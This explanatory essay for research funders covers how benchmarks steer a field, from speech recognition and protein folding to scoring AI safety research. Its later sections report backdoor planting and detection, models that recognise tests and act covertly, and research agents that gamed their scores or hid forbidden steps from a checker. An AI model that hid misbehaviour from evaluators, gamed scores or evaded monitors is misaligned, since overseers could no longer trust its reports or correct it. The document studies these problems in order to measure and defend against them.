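The common task method organises a field around shared data, a hidden test set and an agreed automatic score. Suppose a funder wants software that transcribes telephone calls. An organiser records 1,000 hours of calls and pays people to transcribe them. Every team receives 990 hours of recordings and transcripts to develop its software, and the organiser keeps the other ten hours secret as the test set.

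On test day, the teams receive those ten hours without the transcripts and return their software's output. The organiser's program then counts the mistakes. The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words the software got wrong, D is the number it left out, I is the number it added and N is the number the callers spoke. If a caller says "the plane lands at nine" and the software writes "a plane lands nine", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

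The teams then meet, compare scores and explain their methods. The losers can copy whatever worked and try again in the next round, and the organiser prepares new recordings and perhaps a harder task for it. Unlike a staged competition, this approach works even if the funder never drops anyone.

A funder can follow all this without deciding which theory of speech is right. If linguists want to build in rules of grammar and engineers prefer statistics, both can enter and the funder can compare their error rates. The funder can also see whether the whole field has stalled. But someone still has to choose the task and the score. The word error rate counts a missed "not" the same as a missed "the", which matters little for searching an archive of calls but a great deal for taking medical notes.

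### John Pierce's attack on speech recognition

DARPA adopted this method for speech recognition after the field had lost its reputation. Much of the damage came from John Pierce, the chairman of the ALPAC committee, who published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969.

Pierce argued that people hear much less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from memory. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective on Pierce's letter, summarises his example of a noisy train, where native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research deceptive and a waste of money. He complained that it had produced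 no basic, clear or certain knowledge, and that researchers were having experiences instead of doing experiments.

He was half right about the technology. Software does need information about which words are likely to follow one another, but later systems learned this from statistics and transcribed speech well without a native speaker's intelligence. His complaint about experiments was harder to rebut. Laboratories in the 1960s mostly tested their own systems on their own recordings and word lists, so nobody could tell whether 95 per cent accuracy at one laboratory was better than 85 per cent at another.

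Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Laboratories. According to Furui, Pierce's opinion stopped speech recognition research there for several years, until Itakura, a researcher on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

Despite Pierce's letter, DARPA began a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research in 1971. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the budget at $15 million and describes a plan to narrow a large pool of teams to four after two years. A group of scientists had proposed the target, which Reddy sets out in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. By 1976, a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar and subject. It had to keep semantic errors (mistakes about meaning) below 10 per cent. It also had to process speech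 within a few times the speech's own length, on a computer that ran 100 million instructions a second.

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University first demonstrated its Harpy system in September 1976. Harpy handled spoken requests for documents, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It had a semantic error rate of 5 per cent and needed about a tenth of the computing that the target allowed. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary report, gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91 per cent with five speakers. The two figures are compatible if Harpy sometimes got a word wrong but the meaning right. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where researchers had fulfilled a five-year prediction on time and within budget.

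Others thought the programme had achieved little, and Harpy's design helps to explain why. Its designers had stored every sentence it could accept in a single network. As Harpy processed a recording, it kept only the most promising paths through the network, a technique called beam search that remained in use for decades. The network allowed an average of only about 33 words to come next at any point, so Harpy never had to choose among all 1,011. Picking one word out of 1,011 equally likely ones takes about ten bits of information, while picking one out of 33 takes about five. The target specified the size of the vocabulary but not how freely speakers could combine the words, so a team could meet it on a much easier task than "1,000 words" suggests.

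Harpy also needed templates for each speaker's voice. In a separate test on spoken digits, its word error rate rose from 2 to 7 per cent when 20 speakers shared one set of templates, and to as much as 11 per cent over the telephone.

The group designed its other system, Hearsay-II, for freer speech. Reddy described its accuracy as similar to Harpy's, but his detailed figures are worse. With Harpy's grammar, Hearsay-II had a semantic error rate of 16 per cent on about 100 utterances, all from its own training data. With a richer grammar, the rate was 26 per cent. Another contractor, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, got only 44 per cent of its sentences right, but its task allowed nearly 200 possible words at each point. DARPA had set the teams a common target but no common test, so it could not tell how much of the gap between 44 and 95 per cent came from the systems rather than the tasks.

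Harpy met the written target, but anyone who expected a machine to understand ordinary speech had reason to be disappointed. DARPA then stopped funding this kind of research for about ten years.

### How funding returned

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Kenneth Church (2017) blames the lean years on Pierce, who had accused the field of glamour and deceit. Church argues that Wayne's emphasis on evaluation protected the field from that charge, and that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Pierce can't fully explain the lean years, because DARPA started its 1971 programme after his letter. The disappointment over Harpy probably mattered too.

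Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how Wayne's programme worked. A neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), scored every team on the same data with a measure fixed in advance. When the results came out, the teams had to explain their methods to DARPA and one another. Some engineers doubted that measurement would help a project they considered hopeless. Some researchers resented the constant tests, which reminded them of primary school.

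In the early speech recognition tests, people read aloud sentences on restricted subjects, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Vocabularies later grew to 64,000 words, and researchers moved on to telephone conversations between strangers. In 1995 a good system got about 43 per cent of the words in these conversations wrong. The best systems of 2017 got about 5 per cent wrong, close to the rate for professional transcribers. If the two sets of recordings were equally difficult, the error rate fell by about 9 per cent a year. Few ministers would have noticed one year's gain, but programme managers could use the test results to track progress over many years.

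The evaluations do not explain all of this improvement. Computers also became much faster over the same period, and researchers collected far more recorded speech. Nobody ran a comparison programme without shared tests.

Regular tests can also encourage small, safe improvements. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a 1994 critique, argued that machines were still far from human performance and that incremental work would not close the gap. It called for a revolution in thinking and more basic research. That was partly right, since much of the later gain came after about 2010, when researchers adopted deep neural networks. But shared tests helped bring about this change. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report a suggestion from private discussions that researchers were slow to appreciate deep networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was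 good, and shared benchmarks provided that check. An unfashionable method can win a hidden test even if most reviewers would have rejected the proposal.

Speech recognition systems improved greatly, but knowledge of how people recognise speech grew less, according to an outline of the field's history from the Saras Institute. DARPA got the working systems it mainly wanted, but an agency that wanted to understand human hearing would have needed a different test.

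### CASP and the shapes of proteins

Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins can check their answers against physical fact, whereas in speech recognition people have to decide what the right transcript is. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can find a protein's shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but the work may take years. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years, to test how well software could predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

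Experimenters who have solved a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the sequence and hold back the result. The teams submit their predictions before the structure is public, so no team can train on the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made which prediction.

To score a prediction, a computer lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, then averages the four percentages. Experiments also have small errors, so the organisers treat a score of about 90 as roughly equal to an experimental result.

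In 2016 the best team still typically scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins, which have no close relative of known shape. In 2018 AlphaFold, a system from the Google-owned company DeepMind, came first with nearly 60. A redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on such proteins in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins in the contest.

An official could see the improvement without understanding neural networks or biochemistry, because the new scores were on the same scale as those of earlier contests and the assessors did not work for DeepMind. There was also evidence beyond the scores. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who served as an assessor, had spent about ten years trying to solve the structure of one protein. With AlphaFold's prediction, his laboratory solved it in about half an hour.

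CASP's scores measured current ability well but predicted future progress poorly, as did the distances in DARPA's first desert race. A funder who extended the trend in 2016 would have expected decades more of slow progress. AlphaFold also needed more than the contest, since it was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out and placed in a public database. A high score for predicting a protein's shape does not show how the protein moves, or whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

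### When models have seen the answers

Few fields can keep test answers as secret as CASP does. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can repair software. Each problem comes from a real fault in one of 12 public programs. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and has to repair it. A computer then checks the repair with tests that the model was not given. But because the programs are public, the original repairs are on the internet, where AI companies collect training data.

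In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies widely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. When the record rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

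Its auditors examined 138 problems, or 27.6 per cent of the set, that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One problem's tests covered three faults, although its description covered only one.

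About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are flawed. A highly skilled model that had not seen the problems before might therefore score only about 84 per cent, so one that scores much higher may be remembering answers. OpenAI found signs of this in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that the programmers had added in a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the requirement was not explicit in the problem description.

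OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions. Gemini reproduced details of a repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

Memorising some of the answers can lift a weaker model above a better one. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of problems by skill and has memorised the answers to a random 20 per cent. It will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 per cent and beat a model that solves 65 per cent by skill alone. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation had added to any model's score, so its audit shows that the ranking is unreliable but not what the true ranking is.

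OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is more credible because OpenAI created the benchmark, but its rival Anthropic held the record of 80.9 per cent. The audit also covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it could not show how often the tests pass bad repairs. Automatic checks in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did pass some bad repairs. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026.

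Developers can inflate a score even if no model sees the answers. Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions, and each version would get 80 per cent right in the long run. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of 100 independent results will be about 83 per cent by luck alone. The company will probably keep that version and publish its score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it.

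### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Even a benchmark with secret answers and perfect marking can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 language-model benchmarks that met the study's criteria.

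| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Where a definition existed, it was contested in 47.8 per cent of cases, so two teams can both claim progress on "reasoning" while working on different abilities. The lack of statistics matters because small leads are often due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two models that both score about 80 per cent has a standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points if their results are independent, so a 2-point lead is no reason to prefer one team.

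The choice of questions can mislead too. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Pupils cannot use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The review has its own weaknesses. When second reviewers assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers was only 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

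*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they claim to by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and they should agree less closely with a benchmark that measures knowledge. After excluding eight unsuitable benchmarks, the researchers found that reasoning and knowledge tests often agreed with each other as closely as tests of the same ability did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly.

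In a statistical model of how closely pairs of benchmarks agreed, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, had about twice the effect of sharing a subject. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, might describe a man and a woman who both go to the gym, then ask which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more as reasoning tests did than as other bias tests did.

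These results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same, because larger, newer models tend to do better at everything and Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability. They also sorted the benchmarks by subject themselves, since the original papers were often vague. A funder who pays for better reasoning and sees a reasoning score rise should still check whether scores on unrelated tests rose just as much.

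### When a score deserves a funder's trust

A benchmark's answers should be secret, and preferably unknown to everyone when the teams finish their software. If a field can't arrange that, a funder can pay for a few hundred new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model scores 80 per cent on the public questions and 60 per cent on the new ones, the public questions were probably in its training data, or its developers tuned it to them.

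Someone who isn't competing should score the entries, under rules that the teams know in advance. Experts should then check a sample of the passes as well as the failures. The organiser should limit the number of attempts and publish a margin of error, so that a team can't win by trying until it gets lucky.

The funder also has to decide what a pass would mean before the work begins, and should consult the field's critics as well as its enthusiasts. A sceptic who read DARPA's target in 1971 might have asked how many words could follow at each point. Specifying that number in the contract would have prevented much of the later argument about Harpy, or at least brought it forward five years, when DARPA could still have changed the target.

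The hardest condition to meet is that the score should predict something people want, and the evidence must come from outside the test. CASP's score met this condition when a prediction helped Lupas solve his protein. Adding questions can make a test more reliable, but it can't make up for failing this condition. If the ability a test measures has a correlation of 0.4 with a project's final value, and the test's reliability is 0.81, the score's correlation with the value is 0.4 × √0.81, or 0.36. A perfectly reliable test would raise it only to 0.4, still below the correlation of about 0.48 that the funder needed in the earlier example of three projects or sixteen before it was worth starting many and cutting most.

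Even a good benchmark needs a review date. SWE-bench Verified was rejected by its own creators 18 months after its launch. A five-year research programme that had adopted it as its target would have spent most of its life measuring the wrong thing.

A funder should apply these conditions more strictly when a decision depends on a small difference in scores. AlphaFold's rise from nearly 60 to 87 on the hardest proteins was so large that moderate flaws in the scoring would not have changed the conclusion. A manager who has to cut one of two teams that are 2 points apart needs a much better test, or should keep both until the next round.

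## Can AI safety research be scored?

A score helps a funder of AI safety research only if systems with better scores are safer. Since 2017, US agencies have tried to score several properties related to safety, including how well people understand an AI system's decisions, how well the system resists deception, and whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it.

### Explanations and the people who read them

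DARPA ran its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help users understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). XAITK, a website for the programme's software, lists data analytics and autonomy as the two test areas. In data analytics, a system might label a photograph and highlight the parts that influenced its choice. In autonomy, a program that controls a vehicle might show why it expected one route to be better than another.

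The teams scored explanations by testing people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) describes plans to collect users' ratings and check their mental models, or their understanding of how the system worked. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes later evaluations of users' understanding, trust and task performance.

The studies' participants, about 12,700 people, preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. One team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. It had more success with a structured procedure for reviewing the system's decisions, which helped people find more of the flaws in its reasoning and raise fewer false alarms.

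Finding flaws is the closest of these measures to safety, and trust is the most misleading. Suppose a system gives bad advice in 20 of 100 cases, and users accept 80 per cent of its advice without being able to tell good from bad. They will act on 16 pieces of bad advice. If an explanation raises acceptance to 95 per cent without helping them tell the difference, the trust score will improve, but they will act on 19 pieces of bad advice.

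A convincing explanation may also have little to do with what the system did. In 2018 researchers tested several popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. Some produced much the same picture after the researchers replaced a network's learned settings with random ones. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, one team's account of its work for DARPA, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain.

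Language models now write their own explanations, and researchers have begun to check these against the models' behaviour instead of asking readers whether they like them. In 2025 Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about 25 per cent of those cases. This score is more useful than a satisfaction rating because a fluent but false explanation lowers it.

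### Defences and the strength of the attack

Adversarial robustness looks easier to score, because testers can count successful attacks. When DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019, it cited an altered stop sign that a driverless car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

The usual metric is accuracy under attack. A system that correctly labels 95 per cent of ordinary images but only 40 per cent of those altered by an attack has 40 per cent accuracy under that attack. DARPA thought existing defences worked only against attacks their designers had defined in advance. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, therefore asked for theory and evaluation methods as well as new defences.

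GARD's researchers built a testbed called Armory, which lets testers change the scenarios and test a defence against a range of attacks. A shared testbed can stay useful after attackers have beaten every defence in it. The programme's manager told MeriTalk that cryptographers had improved their technology by letting other people attack it, and GARD published its tools for the same reason. By March 2024 DARPA had handed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The handover does not show that military systems became harder to deceive.

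Accuracy under attack can only overstate a system's robustness, because a better attack may lower the figure but can never raise it. If defence A keeps 70 per cent accuracy against five attacks and defence B keeps 60 per cent against fifty, B may well be stronger. In 2018 three researchers examined nine newly published defences and broke six completely and one partially. In October 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 defences for language models. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The group adapted its attacks to each defence, and against most defences the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

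For some small systems, researchers can prove that accuracy will not fall below a certain level under any attack of a given kind. A typical proof covers every way of changing an image's pixels by less than a fixed amount. Officials could rely on that guarantee more than on any test result, but it would not cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels by much more than that amount.

### Hidden backdoors

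Testers in AI safety rarely know the right answer, but they do when they have planted the fault themselves. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, used this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. A model with a trojan, or backdoor, misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a yellow square in the corner of a picture. Teams built detectors for trojans, and NIST tested the detectors on models that the teams could not see and hosted a public leaderboard.

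Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a backdoor. A standard way to score these answers is to average −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.69. A detector that gives a 1 per cent chance of a backdoor to a model that has one scores 4.6 on that model, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

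*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It is fast but became much less effective on large models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that sets it off. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the contest.

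A high score in IARPA's contest was weaker evidence of security than it might seem. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Nobody found a way to guarantee a backdoor's removal without damaging the model. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. If a detector flags one in an untampered model, a contest that counts only planted backdoors will score that useful warning as a mistake.

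A detector's warnings are also less reliable when backdoored models are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If half the models in a contest have backdoors, 90 per cent of its warnings are correct. If only one in 1,000 of the models that an agency buys has a backdoor, fewer than 1 per cent of the same detector's warnings are correct.

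Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say the traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 125 trillion possible triggers just three fragments long, and an attacker can also use an abstract idea as the trigger. Planting a backdoor seems easier than finding one. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

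Researchers use planted faults to score their methods. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours for investigators to discover. A method that finds most of them has real ability, but its success with behaviours that arise by accident in training depends on how closely those resemble the planted ones. Nobody can measure that resemblance until someone finds natural examples.

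### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve without any safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a general capability score, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, and scores on them also rose with the amount of computing used to train the model. A company could therefore train a bigger model, as it had planned to do anyway, and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

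The benchmarks that tracked capability included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) or avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

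The choice of formula can decide which group a test falls into. Suppose model A is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 90 per cent, while model B is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent. The commonly used Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so zero is best. A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.24. Calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, is zero for both. A funder who wanted models to report their uncertainty accurately would therefore also reward A's greater knowledge by using the Brier score.

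Ren and colleagues propose to define AI safety research, within machine learning, by goals that can be separated empirically from general progress. This is a sensible rule for deciding where extra public money will make a difference, but it is too narrow as a definition of safety. A model that stops inventing drug doses is safer even if general progress is the reason. The correlations between safety scores and general ability also compare different models, so they cannot show what a particular safety method does to one model. A researcher has to apply the method and check whether the model's safety score changes while its general ability does not.

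Desai and colleagues later found only weak agreement between safety tests with the same label, so subtracting general ability from the scores would not fix every safety benchmark. If two tests of "bias" rank models differently, a funder needs to know which kind of bias each one measures before using either.

### When a model recognises the test

Safety benchmarks, unlike those for translation or protein structure, have to allow for a system that behaves differently because it is taking a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

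The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if it indicated that they were in a test than if it did not. OpenAI and Apollo therefore could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

A test score alone cannot show whether a model has become safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, it will misbehave in 5 per cent of tests overall. After more training, it misbehaves in only 1 per cent. It may still recognise half of the tests but now misbehave in only 2 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Or it may behave as badly as before but recognise 90 per cent of the tests. In the second case, the model is no safer, and testers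 will find its misbehaviour harder to detect.

Researchers can reject any training method that makes a model mention tests more often, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make tests more realistic, though a more capable model may still notice small differences. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, argues that AI systems already detect when people are evaluating them. A system whose overriding goal was to be used as widely as possible would therefore do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and the most dangerous system could then have the best score.

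Today's models probably don't always hide their faults in tests, since OpenAI and Apollo found covert actions in 13 per cent of cases. As models get better at recognising tests, low rates of misbehaviour become weaker evidence of safety, but a high rate is still a good reason to worry.

### Ten failures that machines could reduce

The best evidence that scores can guide alignment research comes from an experiment in which AI systems did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

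For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed ways to train a small open model and wrote the code. Training with each method lasted about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of tests before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an overall score of zero, so an agent could not score well if it neglected a benchmark.

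Chen and colleagues also took precautions that a funder could copy. They disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also hid one safety benchmark for each failure from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method with the highest score on the open tests did better than the untrained model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced almost every failure in audits where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

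In one of the study's less prominent results, agents that tried to improve their score on only one benchmark made gains that did not carry over to other tests. A ministry that ran a contest and judged every team on the same single safety benchmark would therefore probably pay for higher scores on that benchmark and little other improvement in safety.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents could work for two days for $960, not counting the training runs, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

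The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores is also partly due to luck. They conclude that people should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that the agents find. Two of the three researchers worked with Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents.

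Some of the agents cheated, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). Most of these were attempts to resubmit an unchanged model and get a better score by luck. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that checked the code. None of the flagged methods appeared in the reported results. Human contestants have the same incentives, so a funder should limit resubmissions and inspect winning code, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

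The agents also tended to converge on one approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This did not visibly lower the scores, but 150 versions of one idea would not protect a funder against a mistake they all share.

In a more ambitious trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best method reached 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agent had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 methods, so 65 per cent is probably too high. Nobody has shown that the gains in any of these experiments persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

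The study covers only failures that people can already recognise and count. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out harder problems, such as how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that people supervise badly. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. An agent trained to optimise a fuzzy judgement may also learn which errors its judges miss.

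### A contest judged by counterexamples

In early 2022, ARC tried to run a contest on one of these harder problems, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. Alice, the imaginary graduate in Wentworth's essay, gave up on the same problem.

ARC's standard example is a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may contain information showing that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen can't tell. Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the right answers. But a reporter that gives the answer a person would believe does as well on those cases as one that gives the true answer. The two differ only when the person is wrong, and developers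 don't have the right answers to train on in those cases.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to describe a training strategy that would work in every difficult case ARC had already published. No benchmark could measure success, so the judges looked for counterexamples. If they had to invent a new kind of case to defeat the strategy, the entrant won at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising strategy that ARC had not considered or one that took a new idea to defeat.

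One entrant considered a thief who raises a screen faster on each attempt, until the camera no longer catches him. A truthful reporter's answers should hardly change between the last attempt the camera catches and the first it misses, since the diamond disappears in both, but a reporter that imitates human belief will suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The entrant suggested penalising sudden changes in the answers when the system's internal state had changed only slightly. The judges replied that the system might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. A truthful reporter would then also have to change its answers suddenly.

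The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won a $50,000 prize. Some ideas were new to the judges, but most entrants had explored approaches ARC had already considered. The judges admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign that an idea had little value.

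An official could follow the argument about the thief without any training in machine learning, but would find it much harder to decide whether it was a good reason to reject the proposal. The attack on SIKE was a program that recovered real keys, whereas ARC's counterexamples described hypothetical situations that ARC said might never arise in practice. A strategy that fails in one of them could still work on every system that anyone builds. Whether that is enough depends on how much a person fears the worst case, and AI safety researchers disagree about that.

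The contest did not solve the problem, but it helped the Alignment Research Center (ARC) find people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton, who is now ARC's vice-president of research. ARC had said that a major purpose of the prizes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. By that standard, the $274,000 may have been well spent, although ARC had no score that would prove this to a finance ministry.

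### From arguments to a score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned part of its research into something a computer can score. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC wants to calculate this estimate from the model's internal workings because running the model many times would not be enough. A catastrophe might be too rare to appear in a test, and a clever model might recognise the test.

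In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest on a much simpler version of this problem. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks entrants to estimate the average output of a small neural network with random weights. They could run the network on many random inputs and average the results, but halving the typical error this way takes four times as many runs. Analysing the weights directly might give a better estimate with the same amount of computing. The contest scores entrants by their squared error, so the judges need not agree on a theory of neural networks.

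Even this contest has needed rule changes. ARC warned from the start that entrants could cheat the tool that measured their computation. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers banned calculations outside that tool and cut each team's daily submissions from 50 to 10, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 better than their own. Almost none of those had a public explanation. In speech recognition, DARPA required teams to explain their methods to one another. ARC offers a separate prize for the best contribution described in a technical report, which gives entrants some reason to explain theirs.

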